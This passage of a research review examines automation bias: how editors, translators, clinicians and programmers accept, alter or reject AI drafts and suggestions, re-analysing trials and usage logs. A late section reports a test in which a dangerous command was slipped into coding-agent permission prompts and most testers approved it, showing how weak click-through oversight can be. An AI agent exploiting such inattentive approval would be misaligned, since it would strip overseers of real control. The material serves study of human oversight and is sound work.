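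In *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) asked 25 experienced editors to correct and polish 2,187 responses from ten openly available models, checking facts where necessary. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of the text, but the editors changed 70% on average. Some said rewriting a section could work better than repairing it. In a survey, the editors complained of invented facts, repetitive structure and over-explanation.

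The collection can't show that professionals rarely over-rely on AI. Editors could skip a response that needed no changes or too many, and Artemova and colleagues discarded the skipped responses. The data would therefore leave out any cases where an editor wrongly judged a response to be flawless. People who are paid to improve a text also expect to find faults, whereas someone approving a stream of mostly sound suggestions may not.

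Later studies examined why people leave AI text unchanged. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited scientific abstracts written by people or by AI. They edited an abstract less when they found it more readable, and less experienced authors tended to mistake fluency for quality. Trust in AI and experience with it made little difference, so warning people not to trust AI may not be enough to make them edit more. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people writing with AI accepted suggestions because they agreed with the content, admired the polish, found accepting easier than writing, or planned to change the text later. Any of these reasons could lead someone to accept a false sentence, especially one that supports their own view.

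### Copy-editors and newsrooms

No study of working copy-editors, journalists or publishers' editors seems to have recorded both which AI suggestions they accepted and which were right, so it is not known whether copy-editors accept good corrections more often than bad ones. They probably do, since even the hurried students did, but nobody has measured by how much.

PsyPost's *Can artificial intelligence replace your company's editor?* describes an experiment by Janssen and colleagues with three professional editors, each with more than 20 years of experience. The researchers recorded the editors' screens as they improved four Dutch business letters, for comparison with AI. The experiment shows how experts edit such letters, which is a different task from deciding whether to accept AI suggestions.

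Most newsroom evidence is about how journalists use AI tools. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), five student journalists used an AI scriptwriting tool for 20 of 26 short videos and said they edited "about half" of the script.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, offers a larger comparison, though not of AI suggestions. Its users propose edits to posts, and about one in six is rejected. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) compares accepted and rejected edits using an effect size that runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). The effect size is only 0.01 for the change in readability, but 0.38 for the proposer's previous acceptance rate. Reviewers may be relying on reputation, or people with good records may propose better edits in ways that a readability formula does not measure. An editor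 could use an AI tool's record to judge how much checking its suggestions need in general, but not which ones to doubt, because they all come from the same source.

### What a sufficient study would measure

To answer the question for copy-editors, a study would need to observe them doing their usual work under a written brief, with their usual pay and deadlines. It would also need the following measurements.

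- **The decision on each suggestion.** The software should record whether the editor accepted, altered or rejected it, how long that took, and what wording appeared in the final text.
- **Independent grades.** At least two experts should grade every suggestion as helpful, neutral or harmful without knowing what the editor decided. They should also rate how serious any harm is and report how often they agreed.
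- **Errors that the tool did not flag.** Experts should read the whole original text for these and check which ones the editor found.
- **Work without suggestions.** The same editors should also edit similar texts unaided. Otherwise there is no way to tell whether the tool made them miss errors that they would normally catch.

The precision of an estimate of how often editors accept wrong suggestions depends more on the number of wrong suggestions they review than on the total. Estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 decisions on wrong suggestions. That requires 1,000 suggestions if one in ten is wrong, and 10,000 if one in a hundred is wrong. The study would need even more if a few editors made most of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

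Researchers could reduce these numbers by planting errors, but editors who keep finding mistakes may start checking more carefully than usual. Grading real suggestions avoids this problem and may be practical where errors are fairly common. If each grade takes a minute, two experts could each grade the same 1,000 suggestions in about 33 hours of combined work.

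## Randomised experiments on what makes reviewers correct an AI

A randomised experiment can change one feature of a review task, such as how much work it takes to reject a suggestion, and measure how that affects the errors people catch. Because participants are assigned to conditions at random, a difference between large groups probably comes from that feature. However, the largest trial below used tables of numbers, and only a few trials involved editing prose.

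### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the person had to mark it as correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 emissions are indirect ones, for example from business travel.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves instead of using an AI, so they knew which ones were wrong. They based the errors on ones that language models had made on similar tables.

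They varied three things independently of one another.

- **Work.** Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect. The other half only had to mark it.
- **First impressions.** The first three suggestions were all right for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half.
- **Pay.** Half of the participants read that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75 on top of the £1.95 fee.

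Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of those had wrong suggestions and three had right ones.

People who had to supply the correct value marked fewer suggestions as incorrect, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI and time spent, the requirement made no difference to accuracy. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject suggestions, without making them worse at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

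The paper's abstract and the summary of the trial in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mention only the missed errors. A manager who read only those might stop asking reviewers for corrections, and the reviewers would then probably make more needless rejections as well as catch more errors. That could be a good trade for a drug leaflet but a poor one for a company newsletter. Accuracy scores don't help with this choice because they weight needless rejections and missed errors equally.

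An editor can reject a tracked change with one click, but a translator who rejects a machine-translated sentence has to write a better one, which takes much more effort than copying a number from a table. If the effect grows with the effort of correcting, it should be stronger for whole drafts than in this trial. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group only judge and another only correct. They didn't test this, and in translation both the judge and the corrector would have to read the source.

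### What people caught, and how long they looked

The kind of error mattered far more than the amount of work. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those in which the suggested value came from the wrong year or the wrong type of emissions. They caught 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

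People also rejected correct suggestions because they lacked knowledge. One correct suggestion made sense only to someone who knew the two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity, and just 21% of people accepted it. Overall accuracy was about 67%, so people must have accepted roughly 90% of the other two correct suggestions.

| Rough calculation from the published figures | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Discrimination |
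|---|---|---|---|
| All seven tables | 67% | 33% | 34 points |
| Without the two that needed specialist knowledge | 90% | 21% | 69 points |

Two of the seven tables therefore account for about half of the lost discrimination. The equivalent in translation is a wrong technical term. In Minder and colleagues' study, the translators often left such terms uncorrected, while the specialists usually fixed them. Making it easier to reject suggestions would do little to help either group of reviewers if they don't know the right answer.

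People spent an average of 54 seconds on incorrect suggestions and 55 on correct ones. They also averaged 55 seconds whether their decision was correct or incorrect, so a log of viewing times couldn't have identified the missed errors. In the statistical model, people who spent longer on the whole task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The simple correlation between total time and accuracy was close to zero.

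### Bonuses, first impressions and attitudes

The bonus made no meaningful difference. Participants had a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75, so it was worth 7.5 pence on average, about 4% of the fee. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that people were already doing their best at a task that was too hard for them. Either way, the result is weak evidence about how a translator would behave if a reversed negation could lose them a client.

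Starting with three right or three wrong suggestions made no difference either. This counts against the idea that people form an early opinion of a system and then stop checking, at least over ten tables. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been too short to show such changes, and someone editing a whole book has far more time to form a habit.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical rejected more suggestions of both kinds and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance and warn that AI researchers, who tend to like AI, may overlook errors when they evaluate it.

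The trial didn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Their advantage also depends on how many of the suggestions are wrong. Suppose sceptics reject 10 more of every 100 wrong suggestions than enthusiasts do, and 5 more of every 100 right ones. With four wrong suggestions out of seven, as in the trial, the sceptics' accuracy is 3.6 percentage points higher. If only one suggestion in ten is wrong, it is 3.5 points lower, although they still let fewer errors through. Choosing sceptical editors makes sense where a missed error is much worse than a needless change, but the trial doesn't show that sceptics are better reviewers in general.

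Everyone in the trial worked with AI suggestions, so the trial can't show whether the suggestions caused the missed errors. Some people would have misread those tables without them.

### Telling editors who wrote the text

If people miss errors because they trust machines, knowing that a machine wrote the text should change how they edit it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* tested this with 297 people who had studied computer science or a related subject. Each edited three research paper abstracts. Some edited the published abstracts, written by people, and others edited abstracts that GPT-4o had written from the same findings. The researchers told about half of each group whether a person or an AI had written the text. Then 159 reviewers, three per abstract, compared the edited versions with the published ones. The researchers picked one of each editor's abstracts at random and paid the editor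 an extra $15 if at least two of its reviewers accepted it.

| Abstract to edit | Average characters changed | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, source not given | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written, source given | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written, source not given | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written, source given | 211 | 77.3% |

When the source was not labelled, people changed about 65 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones. Editors with doctorates instead changed more in the AI-written abstracts. People changed 62 fewer characters when they knew a person had written the abstract, a difference that just reached statistical significance. When they knew an AI had written it, they changed 34 fewer, which could easily be chance. The paper concludes that AI-written abstracts received more extensive edits when people knew the source, but its averages show the opposite.

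So there is no sign here that an "AI-written" label makes people edit more. Among people who said they would use AI for writing, the label was associated with clearly less editing. Reviewers accepted 77.3% of the AI abstracts when the editors had known the source, against 70.6% when they hadn't. The editors who knew might have chosen their changes better, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

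The reviewers' verdicts are also hard to apply to ordinary editing. They scored each edited abstract from 0 to 100, where 50 meant it was as good as the published version, and only a score above 50 counted as acceptance. If an editor received a published abstract and rightly left it unchanged, an honest reviewer would score it 50 and so reject it. The rules therefore rewarded change, which may partly explain why more heavily edited abstracts did better. The researchers also did not plant errors in the abstracts, so a lightly edited one may have needed little work.

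Translators' beliefs about the source have had a similar test on a much smaller scale. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation*, had 16 master's students at a Chinese university revise English translations of a short news text and a short literary text. Each student received one translation by DeepL and one by an undergraduate, without being told which was which, and had to guess. The researchers matched the translations so that each contained eight errors worth 14 points in total, with two points for a critical error and one for a minor one. The score for a revision was

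revision quality = (points for errors fixed − points for errors introduced) / 14

A student who fixed two critical errors and introduced one minor one would score (4 − 1) / 14, or 0.21. Students averaged the same score on the machine-translated news text, so they left most of its errors in place.

| Translation | Average score if the student thought a person wrote it | If the student thought a machine did |
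|---|---|---|
| News, by machine | 0.29 (1 student) | 0.20 (7) |
| News, by a person | 0.20 (4) | 0.04 (4) |
| Literary, by machine | 0.29 (2) | 0.30 (6) |
| Literary, by a person | 0.01 (8) | Nobody thought so |

With the news text, students who believed they were correcting a person's work revised better. Li and Daems conclude that the opposite holds for literary texts, but their only comparison for those is 0.29 against 0.30. The students also formed their own beliefs about the source, and the same weakness that made someone misjudge it could have made them revise badly. Each cell of the table has only one to eight people, so the results are weak evidence at most.

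Li and Daems describe a stronger test from 2020, in which Daems and Macken gave professional translators false labels. Some were told that machine output was a human translation, and some that a human translation was machine output. The translators changed and improved the machine output most when they believed a person had written it. This agrees with Goulas and colleagues' experiment, where teachers corrected an unfairly harsh score less fully when it was labelled as coming from an AI.

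One possible reason is that translators infer from the label what job they are doing. "Post-editing" often comes with a lower fee and instructions to keep as much of the draft as possible, while "revision" suggests responsibility for a finished text. If that is right, an agency that wants closer checking would gain more by changing the brief and the pay than by warning translators that a machine wrote the draft.

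### Wrong advice outside editing

Rosbach and colleagues counted how often an AI's advice turned a pathology expert's right answer into a wrong one. They treated an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

In 560 estimates made with the AI's help, the experts moved to the AI's side of the cut-off 67 times, going from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38. By that count, the advice did slightly more harm than good. But when the experts had no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results are possible because most improvements didn't move an estimate across the cut-off. Serious translation errors are missed in the same way when quality is measured by an average score.

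Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. The experts lost 19 out of 280 right answers with the countdown and the same number without it. But in those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without. It isn't obvious what the equivalent would be in a text, where an error such as a missing "no" is either there or not.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from features such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

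| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch to follow right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. The second row probably exaggerates the difference a great deal. Its percentages are shares of 1,592 and 516 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. If those are the rounds counted, the "rejections" include rounds in which the AI merely confirmed a right first answer and there was nothing to switch to. The cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so most of the right advice they received must have been confirmation. These figures therefore can't show how often people turned down a correction they needed.

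The evidence that the public followed wrong advice more often than the cadets is stronger. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for age, sex and knowledge of AI. They think the cadets' training may be the reason, but the groups differed in many other ways. For example, the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the public scored only 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two options.

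Whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst made little difference to either group. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, but the adviser's testing status made almost no difference to the public. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is generally sensible, but it didn't help the cadets here because the researchers made both kinds of adviser wrong equally often.

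None of these percentages can be applied directly to editing. Unlike the pathologists and cadets, a post-editor has no first answer to compare with the machine's, which should make wrong suggestions easier to accept. But a post-editor can check the source text, which usually settles whether a sentence is right, while a pathologist checking a tissue image must make another hard estimate. Ziadeh and Knoche found the weakest evidence of automation bias among experts doing their own kind of work, so figures from students or the public may also be too high for experienced editors.

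The advantage of knowing the subject probably does carry over. Minder and colleagues' specialists had this advantage, but many of Beck and colleagues' participants lacked it.

### Making people think before they accept

According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), most remedies for over-reliance either get people to consider the evidence for themselves or show them how certain the AI is. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried both in one experiment with 199 crowd workers, reported in *To Trust or to Think*.

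The participants looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two versions of the task the suggestion appeared at once, and one of those also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Three other versions used cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they think before they accept a suggestion.

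- **Decide first.** People chose without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Ask for it.** The suggestion stayed hidden until they clicked a button.
- **Wait for it.** A message told them for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
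| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was right (calculated) | About 72% | About 67% | – |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing cut the acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points, but overall accuracy hardly changed because people apparently also rejected more of the right ones. They did get somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad, with discrimination rising from about 8 points to 19. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI (27% against 49%). Buçinca and colleagues also scored the complete answer, which required the best replacement as well as the right ingredient. On that stricter measure, people followed wrong advice only slightly less often (26%, down from 30%), and the difference could be chance.

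The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the trial provides no evidence that deciding first works better than waiting. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference compared with the plain explanation.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex to use, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though not significantly so. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped everyone pick the right ingredient more often, but only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly on the complete answer.

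For a translator, the main drawback would be the extra time. At 20 words per sentence, a 30-second wait before every machine-translated sentence adds 25 minutes to a 1,000-word text. At the speeds Terribile recorded for the middle half of post-editing jobs, such a text would otherwise take between 42 minutes and just under two hours. Deciding first would take even longer, because it means translating the sentence. A quicker method, which none of these trials tested, would be to list the negations, numbers and names in a source passage before looking at the draft, and then find each of them in the translation.

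In the closest thing to a trial of cognitive forcing on suggestions for prose, Tao and colleagues had students justify every decision in writing. This improved the students' judgement more than forcing did in Buçinca and colleagues' trial, without worsening their decisions on good suggestions. But an editor who has to write a hundred justifications to catch one error may soon give the same perfunctory reason every time.

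Extra work made Beck and colleagues' participants miss more errors but made Tao and colleagues' students catch more, probably because it was attached to different decisions. Beck and colleagues' participants had to do more only when they rejected a suggestion, so accepting was easier. The students had to write something either way. Software that asks for a comment only when an editor rejects a change is therefore likely to raise acceptance of good and bad changes alike. Asking for a reason for both acceptances and rejections, but only on high-risk changes such as those to a dose or a date, would avoid that bias and limit the typing.

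### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations are meant to show people when an AI is wrong, but in many experiments they haven't reduced over-reliance. To explain this, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh effort against benefit when they choose whether to do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. If using the explanation takes as much effort as checking without it, people will go on accepting answers as before. Over-reliance should fall only where the explanation makes checking easier or where people gain more from checking.

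In the example from the earlier model, where a missed error wastes 30 minutes, a one-minute check is worthwhile only if more than 5.6% of sentences are wrong. If an explanation cuts the check to 15 seconds, the threshold falls to 1.4%. An editor whose system gets 3% of sentences wrong would then have reason to check them all instead of none.

Many explanations don help reviewers check a suggestion. A note that a change "improves clarity" gives a copy-editor nothing to verify, and a longer note of the same kind just takes more time to read. A link from an inserted reference to the cited paper would help more, because an invented source would have no paper to link to. A display that connects each translated phrase to its source words would also help, but it would have to mark source words that have no counterpart in the translation, or it wouldn't show that a "no" had been left out.

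In Buçinca and colleagues' trial, the AI's explanation could not have revealed its errors. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised in a picture and gave figures for each replacement. Its errors came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so everything on the list was accurate but that ingredient was missing. People could find the error only by looking at the picture again, and the explanation had given them a reason not to.

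Explanations can also do harm. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, people judging car prices accepted more of both the wrong and the right advice when it came with written explanations. Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Spitzer and others in which misleading explanations lowered people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. A language model can produce a plausible reason for a bad edit as easily as for a good one, so an editor should probably trust an explanation only as far as it points to something they can look up.

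### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

Accountability gives reviewers more reason to check, because they lose more by missing an error if they have to answer for it. It might also help with a motive unrelated to effort. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that people sometimes follow an AI to avoid responsibility for the outcome, which is harder if their name is on the decision.

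According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. The trials described here provide little evidence of how large this effect is. Beck and colleagues' bonus rewarded accuracy, but it was tiny and nobody had to explain an error. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, every editor worked for the same $15 reward, so there was no unrewarded group for comparison. Tao and colleagues' students had to give reasons, but the activity was ungraded, and writing a reason may have helped them simply because it made them think.

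The mistakes reviewers are held accountable for should also affect what they correct. Editors who hear only from authors annoyed by needless changes will learn to accept more suggestions, including more errors, while those who hear only about missed errors will start rewriting good sentences. To test this, researchers could randomly choose half of a group of editors and tell them that an expert will recheck one sentence in twenty and discuss any missed errors and needless changes with them. The other half would work as usual. For a text of 50 sentences, at a minute per sentence, the rechecking would add two or three minutes, plus the time for discussion.

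## Records of AI drafts and suggestions in everyday work

People in a trial know they are being studied, and they seldom have to answer for the result. Workplace software records what people do with AI drafts and suggestions in their everyday work, often over thousands of decisions. Little of this evidence concerns editors, apart from the translation company's speed records. Most of it comes from programmers and from clinicians answering patients' messages, both of whom also correct or approve what a machine has written.

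### Drafted replies to patients

Many hospitals let patients write to their doctors through an online portal. In the systems described here, a language model drafts a reply when a message arrives. The clinician sees the draft beside the message and chooses whether to start with it or with a blank reply, so rejecting the draft takes one click. The clinician also often knows what the answer should be.

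Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed the logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. Use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the prompts that tell the model how to write. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, "use" means clicking "Start with Draft", so someone who clicked it and then deleted every word still counts as having used the draft.

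The system drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that nobody replied to. The 19.4% is presumably a share of replies, because if it were a share of all messages, nearly every reply would have started from a draft. If so, clinicians used about four of every 100 drafts. Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for those written from scratch. But there were about 25 unused drafts for each one used, so spending one second on each unused draft would have cancelled the 24-second saving. Clinicians may also have used drafts mainly for easy questions, which would make the drafts look more helpful than they were.

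An earlier pilot at Stanford produced almost the same figure, partly by coincidence. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) counted the same click among 162 clinicians over five weeks in 2023. The average of the clinicians' individual rates was 20%, but pooling all the replies gives about 14%, because clinicians who answered more messages tended to use a smaller share of drafts. In primary care, pharmacists used 44% of drafts on average, while physicians and advanced practitioners used 15%. The drafts saved no time, although clinicians who answered surveys before and after the pilot reported less workload and exhaustion.

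*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 physicians in San Diego who received drafts with 70 who didn't. Drafts were associated with 21.8% more reading time and 17.9% longer replies, but no significant change in writing time. The extra reading time suggests that physicians at least looked at the drafts.

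Two of their examples show why a click on a draft is a poor measure of what the physician does with it next. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the opening sentence, explained that x-rays were unlikely to show much without an acute injury, and asked to examine the patient first. Another draft offered to prescribe a different dose of a drug. The physician kept the pleasantries, including good wishes for a trip to Thailand, but questioned whether the dose was too high. Both replies count as using the draft, although the second physician kept most of the words but not the most important medical statement.

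Both replies also ended with a line saying that the physician had "reviewed and edited" the message. The system adds that line by default, so it isn't evidence that anyone reviewed or edited the replies.

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) compared AI drafts with 919 replies sent by 100 clinicians at a hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, over 16 weeks. Clinicians started with the draft in 58% of replies, but only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of the total, had at least a 10% word match with the draft. The researchers suggest that some clinicians may have opened the draft by accident.

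The 43% may be too low. By a second measure of overlap in the same study, the drafts that clinicians had supposedly discarded still had a median match of 58% with the message sent, compared with 16% when clinicians started with a blank reply. The two measures are hard to reconcile, given that the typical draft was 50 words long and the typical reply 37.

| Study | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
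| Mandal and colleagues | Clicking "Start with Draft" | 19.4% |
| Garcia and colleagues | The same click, averaged over clinicians | 20% |
| Garcia and colleagues (recalculated) | The same click, all replies pooled | About 14% |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Starting with the draft | 58% |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Starting with the draft and keeping at least a 10% match | 25% |

The strictest definition, which counts only drafts used with little or no editing, gives a much lower figure. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Afshar and others in which clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, and 35.8% at a follow-up that also included nurses. They used only 2.6% with little or no editing. So these clinicians rarely passed on whole drafts untouched, but they could still have kept a wrong statement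 while rewording the sentences around it.

In another study in the review, by Chen and others, about 7% of the drafts written in reply to 100 invented cancer patients' messages posed a risk of severe harm or death. The live studies counted only clicks, words and seconds, so they don't show how many dangerous errors clinicians caught.

### Comparing drafts with what doctors wrote

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 2026 analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-written replies with the doctors' real replies to estimate how much editing the AI's would need. The estimate resembles HTER, the measure of edits in translation, but the target is the doctor's reply, which need not be a corrected version of the AI's draft. They haven't yet measured how long doctors spend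 editing.

Comparing an AI draft with a physician's own reply can reveal what the draft leaves out. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's reply suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the medication, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The advice about diet doesn't look wrong by itself, so a hurried doctor who only had to approve the draft might have sent it, and a log would then have recorded the draft as successful.

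The estimate probably overstates how much editing doctors would do, since they can accept sentences they wouldn't have written themselves. But the same willingness lets omissions through. If researchers also recorded what doctors sent after seeing a draft, they could grade the differences and separate harmless variation in wording from missed problems.

The Dartmouth team also adapted the AI to each physician's communication style, which improved accuracy by 33% and reduced the estimated editing by 26%. Such drafts should contain fewer errors, but doctors might find the remaining ones harder to notice in a reply that sounds like their own. The team's planned user study should therefore count missed errors as well as time saved.

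### Code that programmers accept and then change

When a programmer inserts a coding assistant's suggested lines with a keystroke, the log records an acceptance, but the programmer may not have finished judging the code. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of people using Amazon's coding assistant, found that they often accepted suggestions and then refined them. The study also cites earlier findings that programmers see even incorrect code as a useful starting point.

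Acceptance in this setting may therefore mean only that the suggestion was worth having on the screen. Similarly, a copy-editor might accept every tracked change to read a clean page, then spend an hour correcting it, and the log would record an acceptance rate of 100%.

Researchers can get closer to the final decision by measuring how much accepted text remains later. A widely repeated figure is that developers keep only 52% of AI suggestions. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to Sabouri and colleagues, whose original paper is *Trust dynamics in AI-assisted development*. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) lists that paper under ICSE 2025, a software engineering conference.

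In a discussion of automation bias, Kamalı and colleagues take the figure as a sign of a gap between easy acceptance and long-term code quality, but it doesn't quite show that. Developers who remove half of the code they accepted are evidently checking some of it after accepting it. They may also delete good code because their plans changed. Retention, like HTER, also doesn't distinguish errors that nobody noticed from correct output.

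Rising retention is ambiguous. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, the share of AI-written code that participants kept rose over time from 39% to 65%, and the share of comments (notes in the code for human readers) rose from 38% to 88%. Participants may have learned to get better suggestions, or they may have stopped revising them. The second explanation may be more plausible for comments, because a misleading comment doesn't affect how a program runs. In that respect, comments are more like ordinary prose than code is.

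*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) compared accepted and rejected suggestions in large-scale industrial data. Developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates tended to be associated with accepted suggestions. The paper proposes using such patterns to hide suggestions that a developer would probably reject.

A filter trained on people's past clicks could spare them many useless interruptions by hiding suggestions they would probably reject. It would also raise the acceptance rate without improving anyone's judgment. For someone who accepts nearly everything, the filter would hide very little, so errors would still appear.

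### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents may ask permission before running a command or changing a file. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these requests, cites a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. One participant described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate at 97%.

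Most commands are probably harmless, so a careful user might also approve 97% of them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

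If the testers approved harmless commands at the usual 97% rate, they approved harmful ones about 11 percentage points less often overall. After 50 prompts, the gap would have been only two points, so their approval would hardly have been a check.

People may do better in their own work. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no files of their own to lose. People who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, so the drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect hastier people as well as fatigue. Anthropic published the figures when announcing a feature that replaces most of these prompts with automatic checks, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, even if people caught three times as many of these commands when their own files were at risk, they would miss more than half.

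Users accept less when they judge something larger than a single command. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, typically by asking for a correction once the agent had finished. The approval rate for commands is therefore a poor measure of how critically people read the result. Frequent pushback does not show that people catch serious errors either, since many corrections may concern taste or a misunderstood request.

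In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found a similar split. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices did this more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may hear about more incidents, but knowing about the risk wasn't enough to make people check.

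An editor's attention could be just as uneven. They might weigh every change to the wording but accept without checking the changes to links, tables and references, where Topaz's invented source got in unnoticed.

People's approval habits also change as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic usage study in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so more often. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. Sessions with full automatic approval produce no decisions to count, so the 97% covers only the prompts that people still see.

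Programmers who stop approving each step aren't necessarily careless, because they can watch the agent work, run the program and stop the agent when something looks wrong. An editor could similarly accept all the changes and read the finished page, which should catch a garbled sentence but not a missing *geen* (Dutch for "no").

### Edits that people propose to one another

*Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* covers 3.9 million edits proposed up to May 2023 and shows how reviewers treat suggestions from other people. An edit generally needs two approvals before it is applied, and reviewers rejected about one in six.

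Most of the rejected edits were harmless. In a random sample of 690, the researchers found that 53% made small changes to formatting, grammar or wording that didn't improve the post enough. Another 20% misused the edit form, for example to ask a question, and 26% introduced something incorrect or harmful. If the sample is typical, reviewers rejected about 8% of all proposed edits because they improved the post too little and about 4% because they were incorrect or harmful.

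A reviewer can therefore reject many suggestions without catching many errors, and so can a translator who turns down a machine's rewording as a matter of taste. The researchers' sample also contained only rejected edits, so it can't show how many harmful ones were accepted.

People who proposed accepted edits had an average past acceptance rate of 72%, compared with 50% for those who proposed rejected ones. But the researchers set the rate to zero for people with no earlier edits, which exaggerates the importance of a good record.

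The published averages make it possible to separate out these newcomers, because everyone else's acceptance and rejection rates must add up to 100%.

| | Accepted edits | Rejected edits |
|---|---|---|
| Average past acceptance rate | 72.4% | 50.1% |
| Average past rejection rate | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Share from people with earlier edits (sum of the two) | 82.3% | 62.7% |
| Past acceptance rate among those people (calculated) | 88% | 80% |

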